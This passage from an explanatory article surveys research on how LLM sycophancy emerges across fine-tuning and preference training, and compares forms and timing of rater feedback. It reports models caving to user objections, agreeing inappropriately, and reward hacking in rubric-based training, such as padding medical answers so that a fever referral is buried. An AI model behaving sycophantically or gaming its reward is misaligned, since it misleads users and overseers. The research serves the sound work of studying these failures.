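Scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic. In every row, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, including those where the score fell, the average change was only 0.3 points. The largest increase after fine-tuning came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which uses no raters and raised OLMo 3's opinion score from 81.8 to 93.5.

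The 92% figure slightly understates the role of preference training, because a neutral model would score 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after fine-tuning and 42.0 after preference training, so by that measure 83% of its lean was already there after fine-tuning. Averages also hide some large changes. On the Reddit posts, preference training made OLMo 3 validate the poster more often (from 74.0% to 87.6%) and avoid direct guidance more often (from 65.8% to 83.9%), but accept the poster's framing less often (from 87.7% to 70.5%). A café answer that praises the user's courage and then questions the whole plan would fit that pattern. Whether it counts as more sycophantic depends on which of these behaviors a team cares about.

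Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that tracks agreement with the user, and measured how strongly samples from each dataset activated it. Average activation was broadly similar for fine-tuning and preference data, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The researchers conclude that the models were probably exposed to the most sycophancy during fine-tuning.

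That is suggestive, but counting examples is a poor way to compare the two stages, because fine-tuning imitates a single answer while preference training learns from the difference between two. In all three model families, the chosen answers activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones. Raters could also have influenced the fine-tuning data indirectly, because commercial models that had been through preference training wrote much of it. If raters at a large company made its model more agreeable, a small open model could become more agreeable by imitating it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cannot rule it out.

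### Two behaviours under one name

Researchers disagree about where sycophancy starts partly because they measure different things. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In some tests a wrong claim, such as "I think the answer is B", came before the question, and in others the user objected after the model had answered.

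Every pre-trained model tested already deferred to claims in the prompt. A claim from a professor influenced these models more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the claim that influenced a pre-trained model more strongly than another also did so in the released model built from it.

The tendency to give in when a user objects mostly appeared after pre-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models that could take this test largely kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

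Yao and colleagues also show why a low rate of changed answers doesn't always mean that users' claims have little influence on a model. A model changes its answer when a user's claim shifts the balance by more than that answer's lead. If the correct option leads by 1 unit of log-odds and the claim shifts the balance by 2, the model switches. If later training widens the lead to 4, the model keeps its answer, even though the claim has just as much influence. Post-training (everything after pre-training) widened these leads by a factor of two to twenty. A wider lead makes a model less likely to adopt a user's mistake, but also less likely to change a wrong answer when a user corrects it.

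### Preference training without human preferences

Whether preference training makes a model give in to objections more often may depend on which models wrote the answers used in training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 factual questions, then challenged each correct answer with one of 11 objections. The model abandoned the correct answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers.

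No human rater had taught the model to do this. In about half of the 260,000 training pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. OLMo 3's developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. GPT-4.1 judged most of the other pairs. The pairs contained no clear example of a model caving to a user who was wrong. A language model used to check the answers found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed the user's position. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time.

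The labels therefore discouraged open agreement with falsehoods, but the model still learned to cave. Blank and colleagues trace this to the models that wrote the answers. Under the same objections, Qwen3-32B caved 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone gave a caving rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' caving rates predicted much of the result (R² = 0.76). Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast between the two answers mattered.

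Reading the data and deleting bad examples would not have helped much. The researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour, and this had little effect. They suggest drawing both answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, or having a judge choose from a large pool. Tülu 3's developers had used the second method, and the model's caving rate fell slightly during preference training. When the researchers replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with the Qwen pairs, the rate more than doubled.

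These details also limit what the stage-by-stage comparisons can show about raters, because OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both learned from preferences supplied by software rather than people. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame for sycophancy than human preferences are. They may be right, but their comparisons for these two models can't show whether raters favour agreement. That would require examining raters' own choices.

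### What human raters chose

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) did that with three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes from the site's users. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers used a language model to identify the user's claims, judge whether each was valid, and rate every answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

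The main measure is a margin, calculated as how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The table gives this margin in percentage points, both for agreeableness overall and for inappropriate agreement alone.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
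| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Margin, inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Much of the preference for agreement was harmless, because raters often preferred agreement with users who were right. The margins for inappropriate agreement are far smaller, though they look small partly because the two answers usually scored the same on this measure. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The Arena figure matches the invented vote on the café, so a preference of that size is realistic. But it is an average over very different prompts, and the two answers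 also differed in other ways.

Raters more clearly disliked needless pushback. When only one answer challenged a user who was right, Arena voters chose that answer about 26% of the time, and raters in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment chose it about 40% of the time. This preference is reasonable, but a reward model that cannot tell whether the user is right may learn to score disagreement badly in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar worry about datasets full of valid claims, where raters have good reason to reward agreement but the model learns to agree too broadly.

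The two datasets differ most on invalid claims about morals or relationships, the category closest to much personal advice. The margin was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Differences in the people, the prompts or the task could explain the gap.

Differences between the raters explain little of the gap between Community Alignment and Arena, as far as the data can show. Limiting Community Alignment to English left its overall margin close to zero, at +0.7. Among its raters in the United States, the margin on contested moral claims was +5.0, compared with +19.6 among Arena voters. But this group had too few invalid moral claims to report a margin for them, and Arena voters differ from paid participants in more than nationality.

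Differences between the datasets' prompts explain more. HH-RLHF mostly involves factual claims, while 30% of Community Alignment examples involve moral or interpersonal claims and 37% involve how users see themselves. This mix affects the overall margins but can't by itself explain why datasets differ within one type of claim, although the prompts within that type could also differ. Arena has more users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement. When the claims were valid, raters in all three datasets favored agreeing with these users more than with open-minded ones.

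Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasise the raters' task as the explanation for the difference between the datasets. Arena voters pick whichever answer they like, often in reply to their own message, while Community Alignment participants work in a setting designed to bring out differences in values. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that raters who judge replies to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards, because raters who share the misconception in a prompt tend to favour answers that repeat it. The Arena result fits this conjecture but does not test it, because the datasets differ in many ways at once.

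The answers being compared may also matter. Arena usually compares answers from two different models, while in Community Alignment the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs. Raters can't show a preference for agreement in such ties. Excluding them narrows the gap between the datasets but doesn't close it. In the remaining pairs, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

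A controlled experiment would randomly assign raters to different instructions and show them all the same prompts and answers. Until someone runs one, the contrast is a good reason to think that feedback protocols matter, but weak evidence about which part of a protocol to change.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues report categories with more than 100 comparisons, and near that minimum chance alone could move a margin by several points. The −2.3 is therefore best read as roughly zero, while +23.4 is harder to attribute to chance. Overall margins were also positive in all three datasets when two other language models were used as graders, but the graders often disagreed about which of two answers was more agreeable. Random grading errors would make the measured margins smaller than the true ones.

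Raters were not consistently more careful when the stakes were high. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the overall margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A team collecting votes should not assume that raters will be less biased on serious subjects.

### How far the studies agree

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. After preference training, Tülu 3 caved less in all three studies that tested it, while OLMo 3 caved more in both of its studies and OLMo 2 caved more in its only one. Whether preference training makes a model cave more or less seems to depend on the training recipe.

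The size of the effect depends on the test. For OLMo 3, Yang and colleagues found an increase of 3.3 points, while Blank and colleagues found one of about 20. Yang and colleagues' pushback test always names a wrong answer, and in half the cases it does so before asking the question, so it mixes deference to a claim with caving to an objection. It also applies more pressure, and the fine-tuned model already failed it 60.5% of the time. Blank and colleagues used only objections that named no alternative, and the fine-tuned model gave way 12% of the time. That lower starting rate left more room for an increase, which probably explains much of the difference.

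The amplification theorem is also compatible with small increases late in training. Tülu 3's opinion score rose only from 84.8% to 92.0%, but the odds of agreeing with the user doubled. The same change in odds would have taken a model from 50% to 67%. Fine-tuning can therefore account for most of the final score even when preference training has a strong effect in the same direction. No single percentage can measure how much sycophancy comes from preference labels, because the effect of one stage depends on the model's score after the previous stage.

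Human raters seem to contribute to sycophancy. In two of the three datasets they favoured inappropriate agreement by a small margin, and for some kinds of claim they favoured it strongly. But nobody in these studies trained a model on the human labels and measured the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed only the votes. Shapira and colleagues tested reward models that had learned from human comparisons, but their evidence that a tilt in the reward matches a change in behaviour came mainly from selecting among finished answers.

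Commercial models could be different. The models in the stage-by-stage comparisons mostly have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Blank and colleagues found that larger models often give in more. Companies may also optimise harder or give more weight to users' ratings. The GPT-4o failure suggests that feedback can matter a great deal in a large system, but outsiders cannot measure how much without the intermediate versions and the data.

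Some sycophancy appears only when the model is in use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the message, as an assistant with memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7.0 points on average and by 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Better labels might make a model less sensitive to such profiles, but a team could also leave the profile out when the user needs a frank answer.

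A developer can check its own model because, unlike outsiders, it has the versions from before and after preference training and the comparisons used to train it. It can run the same sycophancy tests on both versions, scoring responses to claims in the prompt separately from responses to objections after an answer. If either score jumps, the developer can find the comparisons in which the user was wrong and count how often raters chose the answer that agreed with the user. If they rarely did, the models that wrote the answers are a more likely cause than the labels.

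If the score was already high after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning examples need attention first. Better preference labels can still help, but they have more sycophancy to undo. If a model starts out encouraging 90% of risky café plans and raters now favour the cautious answer by 55 to 45, the model would still encourage 77% of the plans after preference training at strength 5.

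## Choosing what raters are asked to give

A rater who picks the encouraging café answer over the cautious one gives the developer one bit of information. The same rater could instead score both answers, explain the choice, check each answer against a list of rules, rewrite the worse one, or choose from a wider set. These kinds of feedback carry more information, but they take longer to collect, and the developer needs a way to turn each into a reward.

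### Scores and comparisons

In HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, raters scored every answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict such scores directly, by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the rater's. A team could score the café answers for warmth and for realism about money. If A gets 5 for warmth and 1 for realism, while B gets 3 and 4, the developer can see that A won votes despite being unrealistic about money. Scores can also show that both answers are poor, which a comparison can't.

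Scores are coarse, and one rater's 3 may be another's 4. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) had raters compare the answers as well as score them. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Scores and direct comparisons can also contradict each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for 500 pairs of answers from a small model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. The order implied by the scores disagreed with the direct comparison in 58% of cases. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would disagree about 67% of the time, so this is very weak agreement. Some of the conflict may be disagreement between people, since different workers did the two tasks,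 and conflicts were more common where the answers seemed close in quality. But the workers also appeared to favour detailed answers when scoring and accurate ones when comparing.

The form of feedback also affected the evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several answers. Thereward models learned from GPT-3.5's judgements because the researchers had too few human ones. When people compared the answers, the comparison-trained system beat the original model by 11.2 points and the score-trained system beat it by 5.3. When people scored the answers, the comparison-trained system gained 4 points and the score-trained system gained 5. A team that uses the same form of feedback for training and testing may therefore overestimate its improvement.

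In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the same five experts both scored and compared the same paintings, so the results don't reflect differences between two groups of raters. Their comparisons were more consistent than their scores on all four measures used. The scores they agreed on were still useful for setting the scale.

Flattery may sway judges less when they score answers separately than when they compare them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used four open language models as judges. They took answers that a judge had rejected, rewrote them in a more sycophantic tone, and asked again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer 34.9% of the time when comparing, but only 9.7% of the time when scoring. Part of this gap may arise because judges distinguish between answers less often when scoring. In another test, with answers of equal quality,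 the judges gave identical scores at least 84% of the time but rarely declared a tie when comparing. Identical scores were correct there, but a judge that seldom gives different scores is also hard to sway. Human raters may not behave the same way.

### Adding strength and reasons to a comparison

Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* chose from six options, ranging from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction, or a seventh if neither answer was valid. They also wrote down their reasons.

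Counting how strongly raters prefer an answer can reverse the café result. Suppose the 55 raters who choose A find it slightly better, while the 45 who choose B find it much better. A simple count puts A ahead by 0.20, as before. If "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", the votes become 55 to 135, and B leads by 0.90. The most successful version in the study weights preferences this way, minimising −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference.

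The study's data cleaning could undo this benefit. Raters agreed only moderately on which answer was better and by how much (0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers therefore kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs without a clear result, which raised agreement to 0.878. But if three of five raters find A slightly better and two find B much better, the three most similar judgements all favour A. The cleaning discards the other two, although in personal advice those raters may be the ones who noticed a problem with A.

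On RewardBench, a reward model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0 and one trained only on which answer raters preferred got 91.5. Including how strongly raters preferred their chosen answer raised the second figure to 92.7. Training on helpfulness scores first and then on comparisons weighted by strength of preference gave 93.7, or 94.1 after a final adjustment. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the data matters less than whether training uses all the information in it.

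These differences are small, and they shrank further in the chat model itself. On Arena Hard, where a language model compares the chat model's answers to difficult prompts with those of a reference model, ordinary DPO scored 52.8 and DPO weighted by strength scored 52.9. That fits Meta's decision to stop using strengths for Llama 3.

Training on raters' written reasons did not improve the reward model. A model trained to write out a rater's reasons before its verdict scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The dataset was small and the reasons were free-form, so more structured explanations might work better. Reasons are still useful to the people designing the protocol. If most raters who preferred A mention its warmth and none mentions the money, the developer knows to keep the warmth and improve how the answer deals with the money.

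Recording strength of preference also has a theoretical justification. Suppose one model gives better café advice and another writes better birthday messages. Two people may agree on which answer is better for each prompt but want different models, because one cares more about the café advice. Their choices are identical, so no training method can give each person the model they prefer from those choices alone. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves the general case. A strength scale solves the problem only if "much better" means a similar amount of benefit on every prompt, and raters would need instructions to use it that way.

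### Asking about one rule at a time

Yes-or-no questions avoid most of the problems with scales. A developer could ask raters whether an answer addresses how long the savings would last, and whether it respects the user's right to decide. In the café example, raters might say that A does only the second, while B does both. The developer then knows that raters didn't find B disrespectful, even if most of them preferred A.

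Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, built a large set of such judgements without asking raters for them. A language model read critiques that people had written of model answers. For each critique, it named the principles mentioned, decided whether the answer met them, and quoted the supporting passage. The researchers discarded partial verdicts and kept a principle only if all three people judging the answer had raised something similar. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. In a small check, the majority of three human readers agreed with the extracted verdict 88.9% of the time.

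The reward model takes a prompt, an answer and one principle, and the reward is log P(yes) − log P(no). It scored 83.6 on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers scored 78.5.

The researchers then trained the same chat model, Qwen3-32B, with each kind of reward. Its score on a newer version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with yes-or-no feedback and to 47.5 with comparisons. This is strong evidence for the complete method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the question raters were asked, because the yes-or-no reward model in this experiment reasoned in writing before each verdict and the Bradley-Terry model did not. The RM-Bench scores test the question more fairly, since neither model reasoned there.

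Requiring three people to raise the same point can also remove useful feedback. The most common principles were clarity, accuracy and relevance. If only one rater noticed that half the café money belongs to the user's spouse, the filter would delete that concern. The team could avoid this by asking every rater about it directly, but only if they had already thought of it.

### Rubrics

A rubric for the café might give three points for addressing the rent, three for working out how long the savings would last, and one each for warmth and a practical next step. The judge checks each item separately, which keeps a record of which criteria the answer met (*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

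In most recent research, a language model applies the criteria and people at most write them, which makes judging cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model judge checked answers against an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria per prompt, and its verdicts for 50 training steps cost about $12. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. Writing good criteria is the larger expense, particularly because one general list may not be enough. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a study of long research reports, general rubrics written by people were close to chance at predicting which report a reader preferred. Rubrics written for each question by a model trained on human preferences were right about 65% of the time.

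Training with rubrics can also teach a model to satisfy the rubric while its answers get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions using detailed rubrics and a strong judge. Three leading language models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

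The rubrics' weighting probably explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to correctness or to things an answer should avoid. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way it can go wrong. A café rubric could similarly reward mentions of rent, insurance, permits and staffing until the model lists so many points that its one serious doubt is hard to find.

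A separate problem is that weak judges can credit answers for criteria they don't meet. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, all three leading models rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini's common errors included passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and accepting a related topic in place of the exact point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical check in which a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers every 20 training steps, and the developer watches for a growing gap between the two judges' grades.

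### Combining several scores

Scores, yes-or-no answers and rubrics all leave the developer with several numbers, while training needs one. The usual solution is a weighted sum. Another is a floor, which rejects any answer that scores too low on one essential quality, however good it is otherwise. The two rules can pick different café answers:

| | Warmth | Clarity | Realism about money | Sum | With a floor of 3 on realism |
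|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | Rejected |
| Answer B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

A wins under the sum, but B wins under the floor. Doubling the weight on realism would also make B win, by 14 to 12. But if the team later adds a score for practical detail, and A gets 5 to B's 2, A is ahead again by 17 to 16. Under a sum, enough strengths elsewhere can always make up for a serious failure.

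*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much this matters in training. Its main alternative to the sum puts related criteria into groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. This changes how much reward the model gains from each improvement. Suppose it congratulates the user in 50% of its answers and works out how long the savings would last in 10%, independently of each other, and each criterion is worth one point. Under a sum, doing either one 10 percentage points more often adds 0.10 to the average reward, so the model can gain just as much by learning the easier one. If the two form a group worth two points, the same increase in congratulations adds only 0.02, while the same increase in calculations still adds 0.10.

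The experiment used medical questions and a small model, Qwen3-4B. In the table below, coverage is the score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the answer gets the key decision right for the user who asked. A language model graded the answers.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
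| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With the weighted sum, the model covered more criteria but gave much less appropriate answers. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that an answer shouldn't bury the referral in text. The incentive was visible before training. Naming a relevant item in an answer without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

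Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Partial credit within groups and a single overall score both worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, which suggests that the benefit comes more from judging criteria together than from strictness. No version came close to the untrained model's score of 54.1. The group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the total, and the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues identified may account for some of the remaining loss.

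Strict rules can leave the model with nothing to learn from, because if every answer it tries falls below the floor, they all get the same reward. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, all the answers to a prompt got the same reward in about two-thirds of batches. The wording of a floor also matters. Requiring every café answer to express doubt would produce needless pushback for the experienced owner with a year of reserves. Requiring that an answer "addresses any serious financial risk in the plan" would avoid this.

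*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed points for each criterion with a method from exam design. The method estimates an answer's overall quality from which criteria it passes and fails, giving more weight to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. It beat standard training by an average of 1.7 points across four sets of rubrics. However, it assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, and an answer that is more realistic about money may well be less warm.

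### Critiques and edits

A critique of answer A might read: "Encouraging and clear, but it never asks about the rent, and the user is risking all their savings." This records the fault, how serious it is and what to keep. The critiques behind the yes-or-no data came from *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which recruited more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. Three to five people each wrote 2 to 10 sentences about every answer, beginning with a fixed phrase about how helpful it was. Programmers and people with relevant degrees reviewed the answers to technical prompts.

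Other people then edited the answers to follow the critiques. An editor might keep A's opening and add two sentences about rent and reserves. The original and the edit form a training pair, with the edit as the chosen answer. This pair is unusually informative because the two texts differ mainly in the part that needed fixing, so a reward model is less likely to treat warmth and optimism as the same thing. Editing may also avoid the problem that Blank and colleagues found when two different models wrote the answers, although a person's edits could introduce other stylistic differences.

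Editing is slow and easy to do badly. Some of the early editors ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought were needed, often by cutting text, which is easier than writing it. The researchers excluded answers that were already perfect or beyond repair. When they trained a model to imitate the edits, it returned about 30% of answers unchanged, because editors leave most of an answer alone and the model learned to copy. They stopped the copying by training the model on pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either a bad edit or the unedited original.

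In the resulting system, one model writes an answer, a second critiques it and a third revises it. The system scored 91.0 on the original Arena Hard, compared with 88.5 for generating 16 answers and letting a reward model choose the best, which took similar computing effort. In a small human evaluation, raters preferred the revised answer on 16 prompts and the ordinary one on 7, and rated the two about the same on 21. The critiques seemed to matter most for hard prompts. Unedited answers scored 85.0, compared with 84.5 after editing by a model trained without critiques and 86.4 after editing by one trained with them, but the margins of error overlap.

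Edited answers can also serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the medical experiment gives some support for this use. Training the model to imitate a ready-made set of good answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the result with any rubric reward, and coverage was just as high. But it also lowered the model's scores on science and medical exams.

Ordinary users are a poor source of critiques. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users and identified four obstacles: the model loses track of what the user means, its claims are hard to check, users struggle to put the problem into words, and they don't know how much detail would help. When 20 participants used an interface designed to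 help with each obstacle, they gave feedback more often, and it was more useful. Paid raters don't face all these obstacles, but they would also benefit from prompts such as "What is missing?" and "Which sentence would you change?"

### Choosing among deliberately varied answers

Raters can only choose from the answers the developer shows them. If a user asks about opening a café and both answers assume that the user will sign a lease, raters can't favor trying a market stall first. With four answers, the developer could include that suggestion and a reply that asks what the user hopes to gain before giving an opinion. Each choice then gives three pairs, in which the chosen answer beats each of the others.

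Four answers sampled at random from one model may vary little. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared their choices with answers from 21 models. People differed widely in the values they wanted an answer to reflect. The models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. A set of four ordinary samples included an answer reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time.

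The researchers' solution was to ask one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply, so that each could differ from the rest. Traditional values then appeared in 60% of the sets. To test whether this helped training, they had a language model choose the answers that best fitted a given value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples barely moved towards that value, winning about half of their comparisons with the original model. Models fine-tuned on the varied samples won roughly 70% to 90%.

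Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, the dataset in which raters showed almost no preference for inappropriate agreement. For the first message in each conversation, raters saw three deliberately varied answers and one default answer from Llama. They then wrote their own follow-up messages, for two to four rounds in total. The 3,603 raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They gave reasons for 44% of the comparisons, and went through training, attention checks and audits of those reasons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where raters disagree.

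Two answers can express different values and still challenge the rater equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that in most of the dataset's pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. A team that wants to learn how much doubt raters welcome should ask for answers that range from full encouragement to open disagreement but are similar in length and warmth.

### Matching the form to the task

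None of these studies tested every form of feedback on the same prompts. The yes-or-no method has the best result against comparisons in a trained chat model, but that result comes from Arena Hard, a reasonable test of help with difficult technical questions that is poorly suited to judging advice about someone's savings. The matches below are therefore a starting point for a pilot.

| Task | What to collect | What to watch for |
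|---|---|---|
| Code and calculations | Automatic tests, plus yes-or-no questions about qualities such as readability | Requirements that the tests don't cover |
| Following a written policy | Yes-or-no questions, one rule at a time | Problems that no rule mentions |
| Technical and medical explanations | A rubric for each question, with related criteria judged together and penalties for errors and padding | Long answers that meet many criteria and miss the main point |
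| Tone and creative writing | Comparisons with strength | Flattery and effects of answer order |
| Selecting training examples | Scores on separate qualities | Raters who use the scale differently |
| Reports and other long drafts | Critiques, followed by edits | Editors who ignore the critique |
| Questions on which values differ | A choice among four varied answers, with a reason | Answers that vary in the wrong respect |
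| Personal advice, such as the café plan | Comparisons with strength, a floor on serious risks, and edits for a sample of answers | A floor that demands doubt about sound plans, and filters that remove a worried minority |

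## Choosing when the judgement is made

A developer can ask for any of these kinds of feedback at different times. In the café example, a rater could compare two answers straight away, after reading the whole conversation, or after seeing a simulation of the café's first year. The developer could also ask the user how things turned out weeks or months later.

| When the judgement comes | What the judge knows about the café | Main difficulty |
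|---|---|---|
| After one answer | How the advice reads | An answer can raise hopes without improving the plan |
| After the whole conversation | What the model asked, and what the user planned by the end | Working out which answers deserve the credit |
| After a simulated outcome | One plausible account of what happened next | The simulation may be wrong |
| After days or weeks of real life | What has happened so far | Few people reply, and advice is only one cause of the result |

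### Judging a whole conversation

When a rater sees one answer at a time, a clarifying question can look worse than a confident reply. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asked for code to split a text file into words. One model immediately wrote code that also removed common words, and the code was still wrong after the user objected. Another model first asked how the user wanted the text split, and ended with code that passed every test. A language-model judge that saw only the first replies rated the immediate code as more helpful.

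Wu and colleagues' training method rewards an answer for where it leads. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The answer's reward is the average score of these continuations, where

score = task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success compares the finished document, code or solution with a reference. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1, and a language model grades interactivity from 0 to 1. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation. Under this reward, a question about the café's rent can earn credit two turns later, when the user's reply leads to better advice.

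The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and had 201 people write a document with the trained model, the original, or the original prompted to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original. Ratings of the original fell between the sixth and ninth turns while ratings of the trained model rose, so stopping early would have underestimated the difference.

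The trained model also asked too many questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. The reward may have encouraged this, since it was based on interactivity as well as results.

Simulated users are also easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that when GPT-4o played the customer in customer-service conversations, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages. Simulated customers were also more polite and volunteered more specific details. If a simulated café owner patiently supplies the rent, the lease terms and a budget, the simulation won't show that a real owner might give up after the second question.

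Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the realism of the simulated user matters. They trained the same small assistant against different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. When the simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person, training brought no benefit, and people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time. When it was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. On an automated test, the gap between the two trained assistants was widest for open-ended work such as creative writing and negligible for mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues did find a benefit from training with a role-playing simulated user, so realism isn't always essential, but they used different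 rewards and tasks.

### Dividing the credit between answers

If a ten-answer conversation about the café ends well, the developer has to divide one score among ten answers, which is a small instance of the credit-assignment problem.

The simplest solution gives every answer in a conversation the same credit. The developer samples several conversations from the same starting point and subtracts the group's average score from each conversation's score. If four conversations score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the average is 6, and every answer in the first gets +2, including a flattering remark that did harm. With enough samples the error shrinks, because similar remarks also appear in conversations that end badly. Longer conversations need more samples, since each answer has less effect on the result.

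More recent methods try to find out which answers mattered:

- *MIMESIS* (2026) adds notes on individual answers, which it draws from the simulated user's thoughts and reactions.
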